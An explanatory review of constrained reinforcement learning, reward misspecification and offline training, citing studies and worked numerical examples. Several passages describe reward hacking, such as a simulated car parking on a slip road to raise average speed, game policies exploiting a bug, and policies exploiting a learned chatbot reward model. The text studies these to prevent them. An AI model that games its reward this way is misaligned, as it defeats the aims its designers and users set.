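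Methods that limit the average safety cost can still produce runs with much higher costs. *Saute RL* (2022) recorded safety costs throughout training for several methods on a simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. With constrained policy optimisation, which limits the average, the mean cost was 16.75, but a tenth of runs had costs of 53 or more and a hundredth had 73 or more. PID-controlled multipliers, which also limit the average, had a lower mean of 13.72 but more extreme bad runs, with a hundredth having costs of 83 or more.

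Sauté RL aims to keep the cost of each run within a limit, and it adds the unused part of the safety budget to the policy's state. Its mean cost was 0.22, and the cost was zero even at the 99th percentile. A variant that limited conditional value at risk fell in between, with a mean cost of 1.02, zero at the 90th percentile and 39 at the 99th. Task scores differed less between methods than between runs, so the stricter limits reduced performance little, at least on this task.

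Limits that must hold at every moment are harder to train for, because a single penalty weight for the whole run no longer suffices. A robot may need a high penalty for speed next to a person and none in an empty hall. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a second neural network to set the penalty weight for each state. The paper warns that such a network can wrongly raise the weight in safe states close to a hazard, and that using one makes the weights less stable. Where one violation could injure somebody, a team would normally add a check outside the policy to block the action.

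### What the training methods guarantee

The guarantee a team needs depends on where it trains the policy. In a simulator, a violation during training harms nobody, so only the final policy has to respect the limits. If the policy learns on a real robot or with real customers, every version that runs during training has to respect them too.

Ordinary primal-dual training guarantees little about the policies it produces along the way. Under certain assumptions, it converges to the best policy that meets the limits. But Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the proofs require the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty for exceeding a limit, to change more slowly than the policy. Training may therefore go through many policies that violate the limits before the multiplier is large enough to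 have an effect.

**Constrained policy optimisation**, the method of Achiam and colleagues, does without a slowly moving price. At each update, it looks for the policy with the best estimated return that stays close to the current one and whose estimated cost is within the limit. If the method solves this step exactly, the cost of the new policy has an upper bound:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

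The number δ limits how far the policy can move in one update. The number ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses a single action before the old one takes over again. The bound limits the size of a violation but doesn't rule one out, and it can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows an excess of 1,400 times ε, so an ε of 0.01 would allow the total cost to exceed the limit by 14.

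That is the worst case, and in their experiments with simulated robots, the method enforced the limits. But the practical version only approximates the update and estimates the costs from samples. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that these estimates are first-order approximations, so they are accurate only for small changes to the policy. Stooke and colleagues also cite a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which simple multiplier methods did as well or better.

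**PID-controlled multipliers** improve on the ordinary multiplier update, which adds up past violations and so amounts to a PID controller with only the accumulated term. That update reacts late, and by the time the multiplier is high enough it tends to overshoot. "Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" adds two terms, which raise the multiplier in proportion to the current violation and when the constrained quantity is rising. In the paper's Safety Gym experiments, this damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. The paper leaves a rigorous analysis of the new terms to future work, so the method has no guarantee.

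Later evidence is mixed. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID-controlled and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, say that PID settings rarely carry over between tasks. Their controller estimates disturbances to the cost and corrects for them. In its best result on simulated benchmarks, it reduced the rate of violations by 74%. It starts with a limit near the policy's current cost and tightens it gradually, so it deliberately allows early violations. That makes sense in a simulator but would be a poor choice for a machine that learns in service.

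**Zero-violation methods** offer the strongest guarantee. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, with high probability, the final policy and every policy their algorithm runs during training meet the limits. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions. Anyone using the algorithm must also start with a policy that is strictly within every limit, and must know how close it comes to each limit. For a car, this policy could be a slow, rule-based controller.

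At the start of each run, the algorithm chooses randomly between a new policy and the known safe one. It sets the odds so that the limit would hold on average even if the new policy caused as much harm as the data so far allow. Suppose that the limit is 3 complaints, the safe policy, "send few", causes 1, and a new policy might cause up to 6. The algorithm then chooses "send few" with a probability of (6 − 3)/(6 − 1) = 0.6, and expected complaints are at most 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. As the data improve, the algorithm uses the new policy in more runs if it turns out to cause fewer complaints.

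"Zero violation" means only that the expected cost stays within the limit, and the theorem calculates that cost by treating the draw as a single policy. There could still be six complaints on a day when the draw selects the new policy. The same paper also covers limits on single steps, but these apply to the expected cost at that step, so an accident is still possible.

Li and colleagues relax their assumptions in two stages. If a safe policy is known but its costs aren't, the algorithm first runs that policy until it has a cautious estimate of them, and the guarantee still holds. If no safe policy is known, the algorithm must first search for one and can break limits while it does, but the total violation has an upper bound that doesn't grow with further training. Halving the margin between the safe policy and the limit quadruples one term in the bound on lost performance.

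Their method also replaces the mixture with a single policy for deployment. It averages how often the policies in the mixture took each action in each state, then builds a policy that matches those averages. This policy has the same expected return and cost as the mixture, although its results can still vary from run to run.

**Gradient aggregation** is for teams with several objectives as well as limits. A gradient is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to increase a quantity fastest, and the gradients of two objectives can conflict. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative to adding the gradients up with weights. At each update, the method solves for the smallest change that improves every objective by a set amount and keeps the estimated costs within the limits.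 If the current policy breaks a limit, the update is used only to meet the limits.

A modified version of the method provably converges to a policy that meets the limits and is on the Pareto front of the policies that do. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and the existence of a policy strictly within the limits, which need not be known in advance. It doesn't guarantee that policies will meet the limits during training. In the experiments, simulated walking robots and vehicles met all of their limits by the end, while two of the four rival methods broke a limit in at least one of the vehicle tasks. Because the method never accepts a loss on any objective, it may find only a narrow part of the Pareto front.

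Li and colleagues explain that a team that wants a choice of policies can lose good ones if it trains without limits and then deletes the policies that break them. A good policy that respects the limits may be worse on every objective than one that breaks them, in which case the search will have discarded it before the team applies the limits.

### Reading the training logs

Plotting each Lagrange multiplier and the quantity it constrains over the course of training reveals many failures. If both oscillate, with the multiplier about a quarter of a cycle behind, the multiplier is adjusting too late. It keeps rising while the quantity is above the limit, so it peaks just as the quantity falls back to the limit. Smaller steps or PID control may help. In the warehouse study, the multipliers for large totes and robot capacity stayed at zero, which means that those limits hardly affected the result,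 while the other two multipliers oscillated as policies alternately met and broke the limits. When Kim and colleagues tested a version of their own method that used Lagrange multipliers, its control of the limits also became unstable.

Tuning cannot always stop the swings. If the policy keeps jumping between two distinct behaviours however slowly the penalty weight changes, there may be no weight that produces anything in between, as in the notification example.

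A smoothed cost curve can hide violations altogether. In that example, a five-round average stays at exactly 3 complaints, even though two of every five rounds have 6. To catch such violations, a team should log the cost of each round's policy separately, along with the share of runs over the limit and the cost of the worst runs.

If the price never stops rising, the policy may be unable to meet the limit. As Zhang and colleagues show, the ordinary price is the starting price plus the step size times the sum of all violations so far. Suppose the company allowed only 0.5 complaints a day. "Send few" would still cause 1, so every round would add 0.05 to the price, and after 1,000 rounds the price would have risen by 50 without reducing complaints. By then, visits would have almost no influence on training. If the software caps the price, the logged price will stay at the cap instead. If violations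 are still shrinking, the limit may be within reach and training may just need more time.

The team can check whether the limits can be met by training a policy on the cost alone, with no reward for anything else. If there are several limits, the training should minimise the largest excess relative to its limit, because limits that can be met separately may be impossible to meet together. This happened with the rota for toxic work in the study by Mertens and colleagues. If the best policy from this test still breaks a limit, the limits are probably impossible for this system, although the training may have failed instead. A known safe policy, such as an old controller that already meets every limit, would show that the limits are possible.

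## Checking the reward before training on it

Every training method described so far takes the reward and the costs as given. If the reward for a notification system counts visits that people regret, better training brings more of those visits. It makes sense to check the reward before training, and most useful checks need only a few example runs and some arithmetic.

### Three ways to get a reward wrong

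*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) divides faulty rewards into three types. One is *misweighting*, where the reward contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. For example, a notification reward might count both visits and complaints but subtract too little for each complaint.

An *ontological* error means the reward measures the wrong thing. YouTube wanted satisfied viewers but relied too much on watch time, which, according to Pan and colleagues, harmed satisfaction. A *scope* error means the reward measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a period. If a city measures traffic speed only on its highways, a policy can raise the measured speed by pushing congestion onto local streets.

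To see how much harm such errors do, the team built nine faulty rewards across four simulators: highway traffic with a few self-driving cars, a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They also defined a "true" reward for each simulator. They trained policies on the faulty rewards, scored them on the true ones, and repeated this with networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The results are grouped below by type of error.

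| Type of error | Rewards tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to rank the types, but wrong weights did less damage here than wrong measurements.

One of the abrupt changes happened where cars join a highway from a slip road. The true aim was a short average journey time, and the faulty reward was average speed. Policies with small networks let the self-driving car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies with networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. This raised average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but it also raised average journey time, because the stopped car never arrived.

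Larger networks lowered the true reward, and so did finer control over acceleration in the traffic simulator. In Riverraid, a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement worked at first, but further training on it lowered the true reward. A reward can therefore pass a small pilot and fail when the team trains a bigger network for longer. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the study doesn't show at what size to expect this failure.

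Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

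### When a proxy is safe to maximise

It would help to have a test that shows in advance whether a proxy can go wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a strict one. They call two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy does better on one and worse on the other. In symbols, with J₁ and J₂ as a policy's expected returns under the two rewards, there are two policies π and π′ for which:

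J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never reduce the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the problem disappears, as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it.

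The proxy becomes hackable again if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom 90% of the time scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, once all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

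By this definition, a reward is hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training is unlikely to move from one to the other. Nearly every reward in use meets that condition, so the label doesn't help a team decide which rewards to worry about.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from how people choose proxies. An engineer picks average speed because, in ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Their definition therefore needs a *base policy*, such as normal human driving or the existing controller. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward, over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, is r, and r is above zero. Reward hacking has occurred if a policy trained on that proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

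J(trained policy, true reward) < J(base policy, true reward)

The correlation between speed and journey time can break down during training because training changes which situations occur. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a slip road, so ordinary traffic data contain almost no information about how the two are related when a driver does.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on three of the earlier simulators, a chatbot and a small grid game. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone gave a worse result than the base policy. As a remedy, they tried penalizing the new policy for reaching situations more often than the base policy does. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

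| | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not run |

In traffic and insulin dosing, the penalised policy achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In epidemic control it achieved only 11%, perhaps because a good policy there looks quite different from the base policy.

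A more common penalty, which compares actions rather than situations, failed to improve on the base policy in the epidemic and insulin simulators. A policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision can still lead to a dangerous glucose level, because the small differences add up.

Somebody also has to decide what the true reward is, and two groups using the insulin simulator decided differently. Laidlaw and colleagues treated the patient's health as the true aim and cost as the faulty proxy. Pan and colleagues had done the opposite, taking the view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment.

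### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

The penalty method still relies on one proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward that has the given correlation with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to maximize its lowest return under any of these rewards. If the true reward is one of them, the policy's true return is at least that lowest return.

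The two methods give different guarantees. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations, and let χ² measure how far the situations and actions it produces differ in frequency from those under the base policy. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least:

Laidlaw and colleagues: ( g − √((1 − r²)χ²) ) / r

Liu and colleagues: r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

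Suppose that r is 0.8 and χ² is 1. χ² has this value if a policy spends all its time in situations that made up half of the base policy's time. If the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.38 by the older formula and at least 0.46 by the newer one. If the proxy gain is 0.5, both lower bounds are about −0.12, so the true reward may have fallen.

Neither formula applies if the policy enters situations that never occur under the base policy, because the correlation doesn't limit the true reward there. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the older method still entered such situations. One cause was that the network estimating how often each situation occurs had too little training, and training it more reduced the problem.

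They tested their method on the same five simulated tasks, with five training runs each. It had the best worst-case scores, and its true rewards were competitive with those of the older method. But the method maximises the worst-case score, so its lead there is expected. The calculation also leaves out runs that enter situations unknown under the base policy. A stronger test, in the traffic and epidemic simulators, used 1,000 random sets of reward weights at each of several correlation levels. The new policies had higher average rewards, and their results varied less.

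One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities. It reports the weights under which the policy would do worst, so an engineer can see which part of the reward to revise. This version lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on a quantity that the sum left out.

Both methods need a value for r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues chose the value that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They point out that the earlier study used the true reward to choose its settings, which a real team couldn't do. The gains in the table above are therefore probably somewhat overstated.

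### Checks with pencil and paper

Simpler checks find many faults before any training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) set out eight such checks and applied them to 19 published studies of reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of the studies closely, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them.

A team can check a reward by writing down some short example runs, agreeing on which are better, and calculating the total reward for each. If the totals rank the runs differently than the team did, the reward is faulty. Knox and colleagues used ten rewards to compare a car that stays parked with a car that drives well for half its trip and then crashes. They could calculate the totals for nine of the rewards, and seven of those scored the crash higher, because the reward for progress before the crash outweighed the penalty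 for it.

**Calculate the accepted risk.** A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still make reckless driving worthwhile. To find out, the team takes a safe option, a gamble that succeeds and a gamble that fails, and solves for the probability of success p at which the gamble and the safe option score the same:

safe score = p × success score + (1 − p) × failure score

Suppose that arriving scores +1, a crash −10 and staying put 0. If p is the probability of arriving and the only other outcome of driving is a crash, driving and staying put have the same expected reward when p − 10(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 10/11. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore drive whenever the probability of a crash is below 1 in 11. If staying put scores −0.5 because the passenger is waiting, the threshold rises to about 1 in 7.

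A crash risk is easier to judge as the distance driven per crash. At a risk of 1 in 11, the car completes ten trips for each crash. If a full trip is 10 km and the crash comes halfway through one, the car drives 105 km per crash. Reducing the rate to one crash per million kilometres would require a crash penalty about 100,000 times the reward for arriving.

The same numbers could suit a different task. If the reward is 1 for a finished batch at a factory, −10 for a ruined one and 0 for leaving the oven idle, it's sensible to start a batch whenever the risk of ruining it is below 1 in 11.

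By the paper's rough estimate, none of the nine driving rewards required a policy to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as such a driver and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

A learner facing a huge crash penalty may never leave the parking space, so some researchers might defend small penalties. Knox and colleagues reply that a team can start with a reasonably good policy, or start with a low penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. The team can also state crash risk as a constraint, which lets it set the acceptable rate directly.

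Before training, the team can check whether a policy could return to where it started with a positive total reward, because it could then repeat the loop forever. A reward for moving towards the goal with no penalty for moving away has this fault, since a robot can keep earning it by driving in circles. If odd behaviour appears only after training, the team can calculate the total reward for the run as it happened and for the same run with the odd part removed. If the first total is higher, the reward encourages the behaviour.

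Checking the reward before training can reveal gaps and double counting. If a self-driving car's reward covers progress but not comfort, the policy isn't rewarded for braking gently. If the reward includes both a collision penalty and the car's repair bill, it counts the same damage twice.

These checks apply to the reward, so they can't find faults in the simulator. Some of the Riverraid policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on, which let them stay alive without shooting. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 stories of surprising behaviour by AI systems, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat such cases separately from flawed rewards. They chose the stories for interest, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often either problem occurs.

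Knox and colleagues' survey is from 2021, and driving rewards may have improved since then. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that research on automated driving paid too little attention to reward design.

### Bonuses that speed up learning

Many faulty rewards are added to help the policy learn. If the only reward comes when the car reaches its destination, a policy that acts at random may never receive it. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that seems useful, which is called *reward shaping*. At least 13 of the 19 driving studies did this, using terms such as bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

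There is a safe way to do it, which Ng and colleagues published in 1999 and which Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, uses for a simulated cleaning robot. The engineer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of:

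F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

When the extra rewards for a run of T steps are discounted and added up, every potential between the first and the last cancels out:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T₋₁ = γᵀφ(last state) − φ(first state)

If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, or if the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the total extra reward depends only on the potential of the first state. The policy doesn't affect that potential, so the extra reward changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. It can still speed up learning by giving the learner a useful signal at each step.

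For example, suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and, for simplicity, γ is 1. A step of one metre towards the goal earns +1 and a step back earns −1, so walking back and forth earns nothing overall. With an ad hoc bonus of +1 for each metre gained and no penalty for a metre lost, a robot that walks back and forth 100 times collects 100. If reaching the goal earns only 10, the robot gets the most reward by walking back and forth forever.

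Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving studies. Eight used shaping, and none of those eight clearly separated the shaping bonuses from the true reward or discussed whether the bonuses changed the best policy. Keeping bonuses and true reward separate in the code is worthwhile even if a team uses other kinds of bonus, because the team can then score the finished policy on the true reward alone.

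### Tuning the reward by trial and error

Researchers from eight of the driving studies told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their reward. All of them had tuned it by trial and error, like the engineer in the earlier reservoir example.

Tuning a reward this way catches the obvious loopholes, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic ones in the published rewards. But the tuned reward may suit only the algorithm, test scenarios and training time the team used while tuning. Teams probably train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and Pan and colleagues' results show that longer training can turn a harmless reward into a harmful one. Tuning also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, since the reward favours the one the team tuned it for.

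Bad behaviour can also lead a team to change a reward that was fine. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows this in a small grid game for students, where reaching the goal gives +10 and falling into a pit normally gives -10. If a student changes the pit to +5, the agent starts diving into pits, and the reward looks broken. But with the game's discount factor of 0.95 and a small penalty per step, the nearest pit is worth about 4.0 from the start and the goal about 6.4, so the best policy still goes to the goal. The agent hasn't explored enough to find it. If the pit gives +20, the behaviour on screen looks the same, but diving in really is the best policy and the reward itself needs fixing.

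In a game this small, a computer can calculate the best policy exactly. For a real task, a team can write a sensible policy by hand and score it with the same reward. The training is at fault if the handwritten policy scores higher than the trained one, and the reward is at fault if the handwritten policy behaves better but scores lower.

Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error in reward design. A team can tune shaping bonuses that it keeps separate from the true reward, and it can correct the true reward if watching the policy has changed the team's view of what counts as a good result. Changing the reward just because a particular algorithm learns better with it is neither of these.

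### Rewards from language models, and other remedies

A language model can help design the reward by writing it as code, or by comparing pairs of runs so that a second network can learn a reward from its answers. Reward code is easy to check because all the methods in the previous sections work on it, whoever wrote it. A learned reward is harder to check because its errors may appear only in situations missing from its training data.

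The chatbot test by Laidlaw and colleagues illustrates the effect of such errors. The proxy was the score from a small language model trained on human preferences, and a larger scoring model represented the true reward. Training on the small model's score alone lowered the larger model's score from 16.37 to 9.16. The team didn't train a policy on the larger model because, with enough training, a policy could exploit its errors too. Liu and colleagues combined several scoring models in a similar test and saw only a limited improvement. These results are for text, and a reward for a robot or a chiller plant could be easier or harder to exploit.

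**Discounting uncertain reward** is meant for rewards that come from people or models that disagree. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trains several value estimators and collects several ratings of each action. The more the estimators or the raters disagree, the less the reward counts. The paper reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking in grid games and good results with simulated walking robots, even with noisy ratings. All the ratings came from three simulated annotators.

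The method assumes that the reward is least accurate where the estimators disagree most. This seems plausible for rare situations, but not for an ontological error, where the reward measures the wrong quantity. The estimators can all agree that traffic is moving fast while a car stands on the slip road. They may also come to agree about a loophole once the policy has used it often enough.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method for **screening the training data**. The program first learns what normally earns reward from data that contain no reward hacking. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the program trains two copies of the learner, one with the experience and one without it. It then scores both copies using what it has learned so far, and discards the experience if the copy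 trained with it scores lower.

In four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs each, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward. The main experiments scored the copies using the simulator's true dynamics, which nobody has for a real plant. The grid games also needed a special version without the loophole to supply the clean data. In the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the loophole. The method suits a reward that is right in ordinary use but wrong in unusual conditions, such as when a sensor fails at high speed. If the reward measures the wrong thing from the start, the clean data will contain the same mistake.

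Replacing penalties with constraints appeals to teams that can't find the right penalty. Osei ran a small test of a related idea with a cleaning robot in a grid with four patches of dirt. The robot's reward comes from a sensor that can't tell clean floor from dirt under a rug. Trained on the sensor alone, the policy covered two patches and delivered nothing to the bin. Osei then added a cost for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt when time runs out. The new policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

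Osei describes the exploit as eliminated, but the paper counts one cost event at the end of the new policy's run. The policy had covered nothing, so it must have been carrying undelivered dirt. The "constraint" was a fixed penalty of 2 per event, not a limit enforced during training. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations of cleaning without the exploit, which the first policy didn't have, so these may have contributed as much to the improvement as the penalty did. The experiment used only one layout.

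The paper didn't test a strict limit on cost events, but it proves a useful result about one. In this grid, the gain in sensor reward always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of cost events. A cap of K events therefore guarantees that the dirt delivered is at least the sensor gain minus K. The proof works because Osei designed the grid and knew both ways to fool the sensor. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that in a real system, constraints move the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints. For instance, a limit on complaints doesn't protect people who turn off notifications without complaining.

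## Training and testing before the system touches customers or machines

Even with a sound reward, an untrained policy acts almost at random, and on a real system its mistakes can harm customers or damage machines. Teams therefore do most of the training and testing on records of past operation or in a simulator. Both leave out part of the real system, so it helps to know which omissions tend to cause problems.

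### Nine difficulties of real systems

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine reasons real systems are harder to control than the games and simulations where researchers usually test their algorithms.

| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Training from old logs | The logs show only what an earlier controller did |
| Little new data | A plant has one furnace, not a thousand copies to learn from |
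| Many inputs and actions | A recommender chooses among millions of items |
| Safety limits | A motor must not overheat, even during training |
| Hidden or changing conditions | A pump wears out, and no sensor measures the wear |
| Unclear or conflicting rewards | Faster work uses more energy |
| Explanations | Operators want to know why the controller acted |
| Real-time decisions | A web page has to load within milliseconds |
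| Delays | A customer responds weeks after a recommendation |

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, tested all of these except explanations. They used two leading algorithms of the time on four simulated tasks: swinging a pole upright on a cart, and making a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk.

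Delays of up to 20 steps in the actions or sensor readings quickly reduced performance. Late rewards did less harm, because a learner can still credit them to the actions that earned them, while a policy with late sensor readings acts on outdated information. On most tasks, performance dropped sharply only when rewards were delayed by about 100 steps.

The team first counted how often a policy broke the safety limits when its reward ignored them. The violations came in clusters, for example while the cart was swinging the pole up, so an average over the run would have hidden the dangerous moments. The team then combined the task and the safety limits in one reward, (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of limits met. Violations fell quickly as α increased, but raising α too far quickly ruined performance on the task.

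Combining the difficulties produced the most striking result. The "mild" setting delayed actions and readings by three steps and rewards by ten, and added a little noise, brief sensor failures, small changes to the machine and ten irrelevant inputs. Each of these alone left performance close to the best possible. The table gives the scores of the better of the two algorithms, on a scale where about 1,000 is perfect.

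| Task | No difficulties | Mild | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

A policy that passes a delay test and a separate sensor-failure test may therefore still fail when both happen together.

Later work has eased some of the nine problems. Policies trained from logs have beaten existing systems in live tests at Meta and LinkedIn. Four-legged robots now learn in simulators and walk outdoors without retraining, which reduces the need for real-world data. The constrained methods described earlier handle limits better than a mixed reward does, although most of their guarantees hold only on average. Meta avoided having to explain a neural network's decisions by deploying only tuned settings for an existing bidding rule. None of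 these projects repeated the combined test, so they don't show how much better newer algorithms would do on it.

### Learning from logs

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed set of records, and the policy takes no actions on the real system until training is over. This is safe, but ordinary Q-learning fails in this setting.

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It moves each estimate towards a target:

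target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum covers every action a′ available in the next state s′, including actions that never appear in the log. Suppose an advertising log contains only bids of €1.00 and €1.10, and both lead to a return of about 10. The network also extrapolates an estimate for a bid of €3.00, which happens to be 14. The true return might be 2, because such bids would use up the budget by noon. The maximum is still 14, which inflates the estimate for the step before, then the one before that. Even if the network underestimates returns as often as it overestimates them, taking the maximum tends to select the overestimates.

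A policy trained only on logs can't bid €3.00, see the poor result and correct its estimate, as a policy learning live would. In the 2020 experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained one of their standard algorithms on logs from moderately good policies, and it failed on all four tasks. An algorithm designed for logs, which copies recorded actions that turned out better than expected, did reasonably well on two, and larger logs made little difference.

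**Conservative Q-learning**, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = α × [ ln( e^Q(s,a₁) + e^Q(s,a₂) + … ) − average Q of the logged actions ]

The logarithm covers all the actions and is close to their highest estimate. In the example, the estimates are 10, 10 and 14, so it is 14.04. The average for the logged bids is 10, so the bracket equals 4.04. If training lowers the estimate for €3.00 from 14 to 8, the bracket falls to 0.76. The rest of the loss keeps the estimates for logged bids near their targets, but the logged data contain no €3.00 bid, so nothing pushes that estimate back up.

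The method would lower the estimate just as much if €3.00 were an excellent bid. The weight α sets how strongly training favours familiar actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta chose α by trying several weights in a simulator of 100 kinds of advertising campaign. Performance swung abruptly during training with small weights or none, and the policy barely changed with a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.1, the simulated gain over the existing bidding rule stayed above 0.5% after 400,000 training steps, though the gain in live tests was only about 0.17%.

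They also changed the penalty to suit bidding. Sensible bids differ by several orders of magnitude between campaigns, so most possible bids are irrelevant to any one campaign. The team therefore calculated the penalty only over bids within 50% of the existing rule's bid.

Conservative training doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) trained 128 policies on the same simulated log. They used another common offline method and varied only settings such as the learning rate. Only 38 policies did better than the one that had produced the log. A team that trains one policy offline and launches it takes a considerable risk, so it needs a way to compare candidates first.

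### Learning in a simulator

In a simulator, a policy can learn by unlimited trial and error, including actions that don't appear in any log. The results depend on the simulator's accuracy, so engineers usually *calibrate* it first. They apply the same actions to the real system and the simulator, compare the responses, and adjust quantities such as friction, heat loss or customer response rates until the two agree. They should then check the fit on recordings not used for the adjustment. These checks should cover long runs as well as single steps, because small errors accumulate.

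Rawat gives a bound on the effect of a faulty model. If rewards are at most 1 and ε is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, the error in the optimal return is at most:

γε / (1 − γ)²

The factor in front of ε rises from 90 when γ is 0.9 to 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The bound is a worst case, and in Rawat's small example about when to replace an engine, the actual error was roughly a thirtieth of it. The error fell from 0.50 with 25 observations of each state and action to 0.036 with 5,000, so 200 times as much data reduced it by a factor of about 14.

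Keeping simulated runs short can limit the accumulated error. Rawat describes a method that starts each run from a recorded real state and follows a learned model for only a few steps. In tests on simulated robots, runs of about 5 to 15 steps usually worked best, and runs much longer than 25 were too inaccurate to help.

A model that fits the data well overall may still miss details that matter for control. In a 2020 study that Rawat cites, the correlation between a model's fit and the reward earned with it was as low as 0.07 on one simulated running task. The researchers could also alter a model to halve the reward without changing the fit. A calibration report should therefore cover the conditions that the new policy will create, since they may have been rare under the old controller.

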